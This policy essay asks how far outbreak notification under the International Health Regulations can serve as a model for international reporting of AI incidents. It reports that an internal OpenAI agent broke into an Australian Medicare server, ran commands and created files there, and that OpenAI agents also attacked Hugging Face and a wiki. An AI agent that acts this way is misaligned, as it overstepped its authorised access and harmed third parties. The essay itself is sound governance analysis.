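# Where the Outbreak Notification Analogy Fails for AI Incidents

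## How does outbreak alerting work, and why propose it for AI?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding international rules that require states to detect, assess and report health events that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them, and 197 states are parties. Governments wrote the present version in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the older rules did not work for a new disease because they covered only a short list of named ones. The best-known provision requires a state that finds a dangerous event on its territory to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

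Several authors now propose similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. They are mainly concerned with AI emergencies, the incidents serious and urgent enough to need action by more than one state. Whether the health model suits such events depends on how it works in practice and on which features of disease make it work. An outbreak from the spring of 2026 helps show both.

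### One outbreak, step by step

According to WHO (2026), the earliest known suspected case was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April 2026 and died at a medical centre in Bunia, Ituri province, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The cause turned out to be Bundibugyo virus, which produces a severe form of Ebola disease and has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment.

Clinics and communities have the first duty in such a case. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which contains the amended text, lists in Annex 1 what every state must be able to do. Local health workers must notice disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place" and report it immediately. An intermediate level, typically a district or province, confirms the report and passes it to the capital if the event is urgent. An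 event is urgent if its impact is serious, or if it is unusual and could easily spread. Officials in the capital then have 48 hours to assess it.

In Ituri the early steps took weeks. Four health workers at the hospital in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area, died within four days, and on 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory had tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit and found nothing, but on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus in eight samples, and genetic sequencing identified the species. By then the authorities had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO attributed the delay to clinicians having little reason to suspect Ebola while other fevers were circulating, and added that fighting in the province kept surveillance teams from moving freely. WHO reports a four-week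 gap between first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives are about three weeks apart.

### The Annex 2 test and the 24 hours

National officials assess "events", a word the IHR define broadly. Article 1 defines a disease as "an illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source" that causes or could cause significant harm to people. It defines an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so an event can exist before anyone is sick.

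To decide which events WHO must hear about, officials use the Annex 2 test, the IHR's decision instrument. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes to WHO whatever the circumstances. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and a few other diseases with a record of rapid international spread, officials must always work through four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause:

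1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The facts of 5 May would have met that test, ten days before a laboratory identified the virus. Four health workers were dead and the illness was unidentified, and the guidance in Annex 2 gives cases among health staff as an example of serious impact and an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. The test lets a government raise the alarm without knowing what it is dealing with, which is a large part of its appeal to people who worry about AI.

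Each state sends the notice through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all hours. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so up to three days can pass between the report's arrival in the capital and the notice. The IHR set no time limit for the period before the report arrives, when a nurse may still be wondering whether a patient has malaria, and most of the delay in Ituri occurred in that period. After the first notice, the state continues to send case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and details of control measures. WHO keeps the information confidential at first, with exceptions for events that are already spreading or out of control.

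WHO may act on reports from other sources without waiting for the state to report. It then asks the state to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If the state declines WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is grave enough, WHO "should" (previously "may") tell other states. States must also report evidence of a risk outside their borders when it involves an imported or exported case, within 24 hours as far as practicable. Uganda had such a case on 15 May, when its health ministry confirmed the virus in a man who had come from the DRC and died in a private hospital the day before.

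In the last, formal step, WHO's Director-General can determine that an event is a public health emergency of international concern, a status for extraordinary events that threaten other states and may need a coordinated response. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the affected states first and sets out a separate procedure if they do not agree within 48 hours. The Director-General made this determination for Bundibugyo on 16 May, one day after the laboratory result. An Emergency Committee of experts met on 19 May, and its non-binding temporary recommendations followed on 22 May (WHO, 2026). Legal scholar Reza Khabook points out in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee.

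In its account of the determination, WHO said it was still following up with the focal points in both countries "on the official IHR notification". The formal notice seems to have come after the informal alert, but WHO still took the system's highest-profile step. Anyone who copies the model should probably count the informal channels as part of it.

All of this holds under the text now in force. The most recent amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments, in most cases only until their parliaments approve. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and sharpened some duties, but they did not change the definitions of disease and event, the four questions or the 24-hour deadline.

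### Five facts about pathogens

The IHR procedure relies on assumptions about pathogens that the regulations do not list. Public health officials rarely have to think about these assumptions because they are nearly always true.

Every outbreak happens in a particular place, and Article 6 of the IHR makes each state answerable for events within its territory, so any cluster of sick people has a government responsible for reporting it. When an infected traveller reached Kampala, Uganda acquired duties of its own. Doctors and nurses see the first patients, and the IHR oblige the state to connect them to national authorities.

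Health workers can also diagnose and count the sick. A case definition, the agreed criteria for counting an observation as one instance of a disease, lets a clinic in Mongbwalu and a hospital in Kampala report the same thing. The first count may be poor, as it was in Ituri, but a better test can correct it. For example, a traveller who had returned to Kinshasa was suspected of having the disease on 16 May, but was removed from the total after testing negative at the national laboratory. The Annex 2 guidance allows for serious risks with few or no human cases, so a state can give notice without numbers, but it would struggle to track the event or know when it was over.

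A one-day deadline is also short relative to the time an outbreak takes to spread. Bundibugyo virus passes between people through direct contact with body fluids and takes 2 to 21 days to produce symptoms. People without symptoms usually do not spread it. The virus moves as fast as infected people travel, and health workers can act before it spreads further by isolating patients, watching their contacts for 21 days and screening travellers at borders. Influenza spreads much faster, but it still needs hosts to meet.

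Outbreaks are usually unintentional. Fruit bats are the suspected reservoir of Bundibugyo virus, for example, and a government that reports a spillover from bats does not accuse anyone or alert a culprit. The phrase "irrespective of origin or source" gives the IHR a broad scope, but governments have disagreed about what it means for deliberate releases. The IHR were not written for police work, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures.

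Finally, a pathogen is rarely an asset that a state wants to hide. A government may well want to hide news of an outbreak, though, because the news reduces trade and travel. WHO advised all countries against closing borders over the Bundibugyo outbreak. Within days, according to Völkerrechtsblog, the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days. Khabook argues that blanket restrictions like these discourage states from reporting the next outbreak, and the incentive he describes is real. But the reporting state loses income and goodwill, without giving away a capability that a rival would like to understand.

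### Who wants to copy the model, and which parts

The plainest call for an AI version of outbreak alerting comes from *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion piece by Jon Truby, who holds a chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore (NUS) Centre for International Law. The piece circulates in reposts. It appears to have run first in TIME magazine, since the Centre's announcement of a later article, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, calls the later article his second op-ed in TIME.

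Truby argues that governments have rules to prevent AI harm and technical manuals for restoring networks, but have not settled who decides that an incident has become an international emergency, who talks to the public, or who keeps governments in contact if normal lines fail. He starts with a definition agreed in advance. He defines an AI emergency as an "extraordinary event", a phrase taken from the IHR, that arises from how people build or use AI or from its failure, threatens grave harm across borders, and exceeds what any one country can handle. He insists that the definition cover events in which officials only suspect AI, because the first signs will probably look like an ordinary outage and proof may never come. The Annex 2 test similarly covers illnesses whose cause is unknown.

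The rest of Truby's plan consists of shared triggers with a severity scale, a named global coordinator, compatible reporting systems, a round-the-clock contact point in every country, and a list of containment measures such as slowing risky AI services or putting infrastructure under manual control. He would house it in the United Nations without creating a new agency. He credits the IHR only for the last step, WHO's power to declare an emergency and coordinate action. He credits rapid notification to the treaties on nuclear accidents and the contact points to conventions on cybercrime, although the IHR have both. He also wants countries and companies to exchange essential information "in minutes, not days", a far shorter deadline than WHO's. His op-ed sketches the plan, and he does not try to test whether the borrowed parts would work.

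*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops one of those parts further. It sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination, and models one of them on the short list of diseases that states must always notify. Under that criterion, three kinds of incident would trigger escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft or leakage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it); and loss of control by the developer (the company that trained the model). The paper's reason is that such incidents leave little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single party sees both the cause and the damage.

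Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation and two for alerts to other states, while the criteria excluded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The framework did well on sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear. This was a desk exercise by the people who designed the criteria, so it offers some evidence on whether the criteria sort known incidents sensibly, but none on whether a company or government would have reported them. The analogy is also weaker where AI incidents lack case definitions, a problem Gomez and colleagues recognise in general terms when they attribute failed triggers to missing definitions and data. Annex 2 can require notification of a single smallpox case because WHO maintains a case definition for smallpox, but "loss of developer control" has no comparable definition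 yet. In a companion post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that thresholds work only if it is clear who holds which data at each stage of an incident.

Others borrow more loosely. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, focus on surveillance, the routine watching that comes before any alert. A table in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the IHR's reporting and cross-regional tracking as useful experience for AI, but in connection with shared testing tools for national regulators. For the danger of losing control of AI, it lists the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which is odd if the IHR is the natural template for AI emergencies. A post on crisis planning, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, raises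 Truby's question about who decides in almost the same words and calls the problem "fundamentally institutional".

Some proposals draw on fields other than public health. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) starts from nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life sciences research. Companies in those industries must promptly notify a government agency of incidents, and the paper proposes that AI providers do the same, perhaps through emergency phone lines like the US nuclear regulator's. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. Under this proposal the company gives the first warning, whereas under the IHR the state does, so proposals modeled on public health also have to explain how the state would learn of an incident.

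### The defeat test

Critics of the health model can point to five differences, one for each of the facts above. AI incidents start inside companies. They often have no cases to count. They can spread at network speed, someone may have caused them on purpose, and they may reveal capabilities that states keep secret. These differences alone do not show that an alert system for AI would fail.

Even if AI incidents are unlike outbreaks, an alert system for them could still work. The IHR give some reason to expect this, because they already apply to events that are unlike infections. A radiation leak infects nobody and has no incubation period, yet a state may have to notify WHO of it under the same Article 6. If the notice involves the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, WHO must pass it on to the agency immediately. But a leak still has a location, and instruments can measure it,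 so the example shows only that a duty to warn can apply when some of the five facts are missing, not when all of them are.

One test connects the two claims. A difference between outbreaks and AI incidents defeats an alert system only if it makes early warning impossible or useless. Other differences change who warns whom, about what, and when. Warning is impossible if nobody who could give it sees the signs in time, or if those who see them can't be persuaded or compelled to report them. It is useless if the recipients can do nothing useful with it because it comes too late, it tells them too little, or no countermeasure exists.

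A critic of an AI incident alerting system has to show more than that its alerts would often be late or incomplete, because such alerts can still be worth having. The Bundibugyo warning came about three weeks after the first known symptoms, when 80 people had died, and the virus had no vaccine. It was a bad warning by the standard of a well-run system, but Uganda still used the days after 15 May to quarantine contacts, send response teams to the border and step up screening.

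The test can also be too lenient, because almost any single difference looks survivable if designers may change the system freely. A system with different reporters, triggers and deadlines may have little of the IHR left in it, but whether it still counts as a health-style system matters less than whether the warnings arrive. The more serious worry is that the differences could compound. For example, a government might require developers to report incidents inside their companies, then withhold a report because it describes a capability the government wants to keep secret.

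## Who gives the warning when an incident starts in a company?

Article 6 of WHO's regulations requires each state to warn of events "within its territory". This works for disease because the clinic, the laboratory and the health ministry are normally in the same country as the patient, so the state that has to report can also see what is happening.

An AI incident can involve several countries. For example, a company in one country trains a model and runs it on computers in a second. A customer in a third uses it as an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, and the agent damages a system in a fourth. A rule about events "within its territory" could apply to any of the four governments. The developer's government is usually best placed to find out what happened, and the victim's government has the most reason to care, but neither country is more clearly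 the place where the event occurred.

Article 9, which covers risks outside a state's borders, fills part of the gap. It applies to human cases, animals or insects carrying infection, and contaminated goods, all of which officials can find at a border or in a clinic. It does not list commands sent over a network, so anyone copying the article would have to add them, which is easy. The harder problem is that the duty begins only when a state receives evidence, and the evidence of an AI incident is usually in a company's logs.

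### The Medicare breach, date by date

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach did little harm, but it is unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

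OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by a government agency, Services Australia. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

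Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company was looking through old training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), because its agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Pairing the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

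The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

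The delay had three parts. Nobody knew for up to 54 days, then OpenAI knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and then the news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government. A deadline of 24 hours from assessment, like the one in the IHR, would have shortened only the 29 days. It could have brought the warning forward to about 13 August, which would have been useful because other agents or hackers could have found the hole in the portal until Services Australia began fixing it in mid-September. The nine days are a separate failure, and an Australian contact point monitored at all hours would be a cheap remedy.

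Suppose Australia and the United States had both joined an AI treaty that copied Article 6. The breach would probably have passed a copy of the Annex 2 test, since it was unusual and crossed a border. Who would have had to notify whom?

If the event took place where the damage was, Australia had to notify the international body, even though it was also the country that needed the warning. It had nothing to report before 11 September. Its own systems had missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

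If the event took place where the company is, the United States had to give notice. But American officials would first have had to hear from OpenAI, and Article 6 does not bind companies. Their notice would also have gone to the international body, not to Australia. Article 11 limits how widely WHO may share a notification at first, so Australia would have depended on the body treating it as an affected party. If the computers running the agent were in a third country, that country could also have had a duty to notify, though it would have known less than the other two.

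The most sensible answer comes from an expanded Article 9, under which the United States should have reported a risk it had learned of in Australia. The same gap remains, though, because on every reading the states' duties start only after the company discloses the breach. Australia could in principle have found the breach itself, but it didn't. A copy of Article 6 therefore needs domestic law that requires companies to report incidents to a government. Health systems already have such requirements. Local health workers must report upwards, and the National Focal Point has to gather input from clinics and hospitals.

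### The reporting duties that exist

A few governments have started to build this layer for AI. The table lists the main duties on developers. The information on the EU AI Act comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and the information on the EU's Code of Practice and the two American state laws comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). "Provider" is the EU's word for the company that puts a model or system on the market, and "systemic risk" is used to identify the most capable general-purpose models.

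| Law | Who must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European AI Office | "Without undue delay", with no fixed period |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of AI systems | Member states' authorities, or the AI Office directly for a class of providers defined in 2026 | A graduated schedule |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Providers that sign it | European AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; other periods for other harms |
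| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State government | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

California's 24-hour deadline matches WHO's, but it applies only to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, which is binding and carries fines. The obvious weakness for a case like Medicare is that all the recipients are in Europe, California or New York. Gomez and colleagues also point out that most of the duties under the AI Act and SB 53 begin only once harm has occurred. A break-in that exposed no patient records might therefore not have triggered them.

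Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, Australia, India, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. They broke a reporting duty into four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own (France and Germany rely on EU law, and the other eight have nothing). Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no developer in the sampled jurisdictions currently has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

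Australia had 45 provisions across the four areas of AI governance that the study covered, among the most in the sample, but just two dealt with reporting serious incidents. The only one that applied to developers was non-binding guidance.

India, Israel and Korea send AI incidents largely through channels built for something else, such as cyber incidents, financial crime or online safety. This helps because the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them, and the firms know where to report. But these channels keep their original reporting triggers, so an AI incident with no leak of personal data, no service outage and no suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however serious it is. According to OpenAI, the Medicare breach involved no personal data and no outage, so it closely fits this description. However, Schwab and colleagues finished their dataset in July,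 before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach.

Governments can change what triggers a report under existing rules without building a new reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when they suspect the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cyber agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. Korea's financial guidelines go furthest in one respect, because they call for a report when there is only a concern that a systemic incident may occur. However, they are voluntary and cover financial companies, not the developers whose models those companies use.

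A harder problem to fix is that every duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no one is responsible for putting the reports together, as WHO is for disease. If models from several companies failed in the same way in several countries, each company might file a correct report, or decide that its own share was too small to report, and no office in any of the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

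### The case for making developers report

Schwab and colleagues take the term "detection asymmetry" from Gomez and colleagues. It means that developers hold the first evidence of a safety problem and also decide whether to tell anyone else. The people affected may not know that an AI system was involved, or that anything has happened. Reporting can damage the developer's reputation, expose it to legal action and take up staff time, while most of the benefit goes to others. Developers who are free to choose will therefore report less, and later, than everyone else would like, so the proposed solution is to make reporting mandatory.

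There is strong evidence that developers see more than anyone else. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at that parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. But developers' advantage isn't total, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Developers also have a blind spot, because the damage from a misused or stolen model happens outside their systems.

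The evidence that developers will keep quiet is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to the inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. In another case, when its agents attacked a wiki, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Yet OpenAI emailed Services Australia without being forced to. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI later told the New South Wales government about a different hack within 48 hours, though again no law required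 it.

Taken at face value, Kwon's explanation suggests that a clear standard and a list of contacts would have removed much of the obstacle to reporting, without any threat of a fine. Article 8 of the IHR already covers a reporter who wants more facts. A state with too little information to complete the Annex 2 test should keep WHO advised anyway. But admitting the Medicare incident carried little risk for the companies. In the incidents that matter most, a company could expect lawsuits, a lost product launch or a criminal inquiry, and would be least willing to report voluntarily. The case for a legal duty rests more on those incidents than on what happened in Australia. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

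A duty to report is not enough by itself, though. Most of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI knew anything, and a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Searching is expensive. OpenAI said its review covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. A developer under less public pressure could easily decide not to search, and a penalty for late reporting would give it another reason not to. The IHR require countries to notify and also, under Article 5, to maintain the capacity to detect. An AI version needs both duties, and the second may do more good. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, and Kwon credited this for the faster notice to New South Wales.

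### Hospitals also know first

A public health official could fairly say that none of this is special to AI, because governments also rely on others to discover outbreaks. Hospital staff in Ituri were the first to see the 2026 Ebola outbreak, and the patient in Uganda's imported case died in a private hospital. Private laboratories have test results before any ministry does. States solved this by requiring clinics and laboratories to report, and they could require the same of developers.

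This objection refutes the broad claim that a warning system can't work when the first evidence is in private hands, but a developer still differs from a hospital. A hospital is one of many places where an outbreak can surface. If a clinic in Mongbwalu stays silent, the next patient may go to another clinic, or a traveller may fall ill in Kampala, so the silence delays detection but doesn't hide the outbreak for good. When a company's internal test goes wrong, the only evidence may be a set of logs that nobody outside the company can read, so if the company stays silent, others may never learn of the incident.

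An outbreak report also rarely gives other hospitals a competitive advantage. But rivals may learn from an AI developer's report how its models behave in training, where its controls are weak and how far along an unreleased system is.

Liability probably matters most. A doctor who reports Ebola did not cause it, whereas a developer usually reports on what its own product did. A laboratory that lets a pathogen escape has the same reasons to hesitate as a developer. Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. India's plans for a national AI incident database deliberately separate reporting from punishment. Australia may offer something similar. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from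 penalties. But the same Australian review also proposed a criminal offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm, so a lawyer advising a developer would weigh that protection against the risk of prosecution.

Because there are so few reporters, they are easy to find. A health ministry has to train thousands of nurses to recognise an unusual death, while a regulator could keep the mobile number of a responsible person at every frontier developer. One company's search turned up incidents at more than 100 organisations, most of which would presumably have struggled to identify the cause themselves. But having few reporters makes it harder to check whether they report everything. When there are many clinics, an official can notice that one has stopped reporting cases that its neighbours still see. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether there was no incident or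 the developer concealed one. The regulator would need access to the logs, inspectors inside the company, or protected employees willing to talk. That is more intrusive than most disease reporting, but feasible with so few companies.

The advantage disappears once the weights leave the developer's control, because the developer may see nothing of what the model does. Operators and victims then have the first evidence, and they are numerous and scattered, much more like clinics than the developer is. A notification system built only around frontier developers would miss these incidents.

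### Reporting straight to an international body

One remedy is to let companies report directly to an international organisation, which avoids the argument about territory. The nearest model in the IHR is the Article 9 rule that lets WHO take up unofficial reports and ask the state concerned to verify them. Under a similar rule in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have written to the organisation in August, the organisation would have called Australia's contact point, and Australia would have had 24 hours to send a first reply. In public health the rule is useful when a government knows about an outbreak and keeps quiet, whereas here it would inform a government that doesn't know about the incident.

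A 2026 amendment to EU law requires a defined class of providers to report directly to the European AI Office instead of going through member states. The AI Office is entitled to those reports because EU law binds the companies and backs the duty with fines. A global body would have no such law behind it. The IHR allow WHO to consider reports from private sources but do not require those sources to report, so states with power over the companies would have to impose the obligation. Zhang and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves individual US states such as California to impose the duty.

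The Article 9 default on confidentiality would also need changing. WHO has to share the reports it receives with states, and may protect a source's identity only where it can justify doing so. A developer that fears lawsuits would want confidentiality to be the default. A body that receives reports from every large developer would also need technical staff who can tell a serious failure from a routine one. Those staff could also notice when similar failures appear at different companies, which Schwab and colleagues found nobody was doing.

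Direct reporting looks like a good supplement to national law but a weak substitute for it. A voluntary version could start with little more than a shared inbox, an agreed form and a current list of national contacts, and it would have helped with Medicare.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than firms, for meeting minimum standards. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money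 laundering.

Trager and colleagues designed the scheme around licences for powerful models, AI firms and large data centres, so incident reporting would be an addition, but it would fit well. A standard could require each state to make its developers report incidents to a national regulator, and to make that regulator warn any country affected. The duty to warn would then depend on which country's developer was involved, which is much easier to establish than where the event occurred. In the Medicare case, the duty would clearly have fallen on the United States.

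The scheme would be enforced through trade. Enforcing a treaty usually requires some state to take the risk of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export rules a condition of certification, so that enforcement happens by default and states would have to act together to avoid it. Small states without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. In larger states, the organisation would leave monitoring to domestic regulators, which lowers the risk that a rival learns trade secrets through an inspection.

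This is appealing in principle but hard to imagine happening soon. The developers that matter most are in the United States and China, so an effective sanction would require other countries to close their markets to American or Chinese AI. Schwab and colleagues summarise the sceptic Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments can't bind an American government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over civil aviation or nuclear power, and that some states might use monitoring to study their rivals' most advanced firms. Certification also tests a state's laws and capacity rather than its response to a particular incident, so a fully certified United States could still have had a developer that took 54 days to find a breach in its own logs.

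Australia has chosen a quicker and narrower route by putting the duty on foreign developers itself. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, says the recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting within set timeframes. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

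Under a law of this kind, the developer would warn the country at risk directly, and nobody would first have to settle whose territory the event was in. This works only if the developer cares about access to that country's market. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to Sydney to apologise, but a smaller or poorer country could not count on the same attention. If many countries passed such laws separately, a developer with an incident affecting 100 organisations might face dozens of forms and deadlines in the same week, so countries have a practical reason to agree on one form and one place to send it.

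## What can be counted when there are no cases?

If countries do agree on one form for AI incidents, they will also have to agree on what to write in it. After first notifying WHO of an outbreak, a health ministry sends numbers of cases and deaths, which WHO can add to those from neighbouring countries. For most kinds of AI incident, nobody has figures that can be combined in this way.

### What case counts do

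The case definition for Ebola sorts patients into suspected, probable and confirmed cases, so officials can compare counts from different clinics and dates. Counts over time give them a baseline, the normal number of cases for the place and season, without which the IHR's phrase "above expected levels" would mean little. Counts also show how fast cases are doubling and let epidemiologists estimate the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows while this number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. The IHR never mention reproduction numbers, but officials use them in practice to judge the risk of international spread, according to Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the fuller version of their stress-testing study.

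Officials can also divide deaths by cases to see how severe an outbreak is. In Ituri, 80 deaths among 246 suspected cases gave a ratio of about 33%. The figure was rough, because some of those patients probably had another illness and clinics had missed other cases. But further testing could improve it, and doctors could compare it with the ratios from earlier Ebola outbreaks.

### Why AI reports don't add up

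A popular AI system can fail in the same way thousands of times, and nobody has settled whether that is one incident or thousands. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, records one incident for each distinct way of failing and files notable repeats as "variants". Another database could reasonably count every repeat. As Gomez and colleagues note, the same facts can appear as one serious incident or ten thousand minor ones, and the choice of method can determine whether the total crosses a threshold. The July attack on Hugging Face could likewise count as one incident or as hundreds, because hundreds of agents took part. The study's own list has the same problem, since two of its ten test incidents draw on the same database record.

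AI incidents also lack a confirming test. The AI Incident Database's criterion is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. OpenAI could check this in its logs for the Medicare breach. But if someone has a psychotic episode after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can rerun those months without the chatbot. More than a third of recent incidents also have no known developer. Drug regulators can trace a bad reaction to a particular batch of pills, but Gomez and colleagues compare most AI incident data to a report that "a medicine caused harm", without the medicine's name.

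A count needs a denominator too, the number of people or uses that could have produced a case. A hundred harmful conversations would be alarming for a chatbot with a thousand users but barely noticeable for one with 700 million. Developers know how many people use their products, but the rates they publish are hard to compare. OpenAI found that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found severe "disempowerment potential", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's rate is a share of users, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week, 0.1% of conversations could involve up to 1% of users.

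The hardest problem may be the reporting rate. Suppose that chatbots harm 1,000 people a month and 5% of them report it, so a regulator receives 50 reports. Newspapers then cover the problem, and the next month 10% of victims report. The regulator now receives 100 reports, although the harm hasn't changed. It would also receive 100 if the number of victims had fallen to 800 and 12.5% of them had reported. The number of reports equals the number of victims multiplied by the share who report, so a rise in reports can show how harm has changed only if that share is stable or somebody has measured it.

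Changes in reporting also distort severity ratios. If ten of the 1,000 victims die each month and their families report every death, the apparent death rate falls from 20% to 10% when total reports double from 50 to 100, even though the true rate stays at 1%.

This probably happens with real data. Databases recorded fewer discrimination incidents in 2025, but Gomez and colleagues know of no evidence that discrimination by AI systems had eased. In the other direction, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs its own AI incident monitor, noted in 2024 that media-reported incidents had risen steeply since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, and a count of news stories can't separate the two effects.

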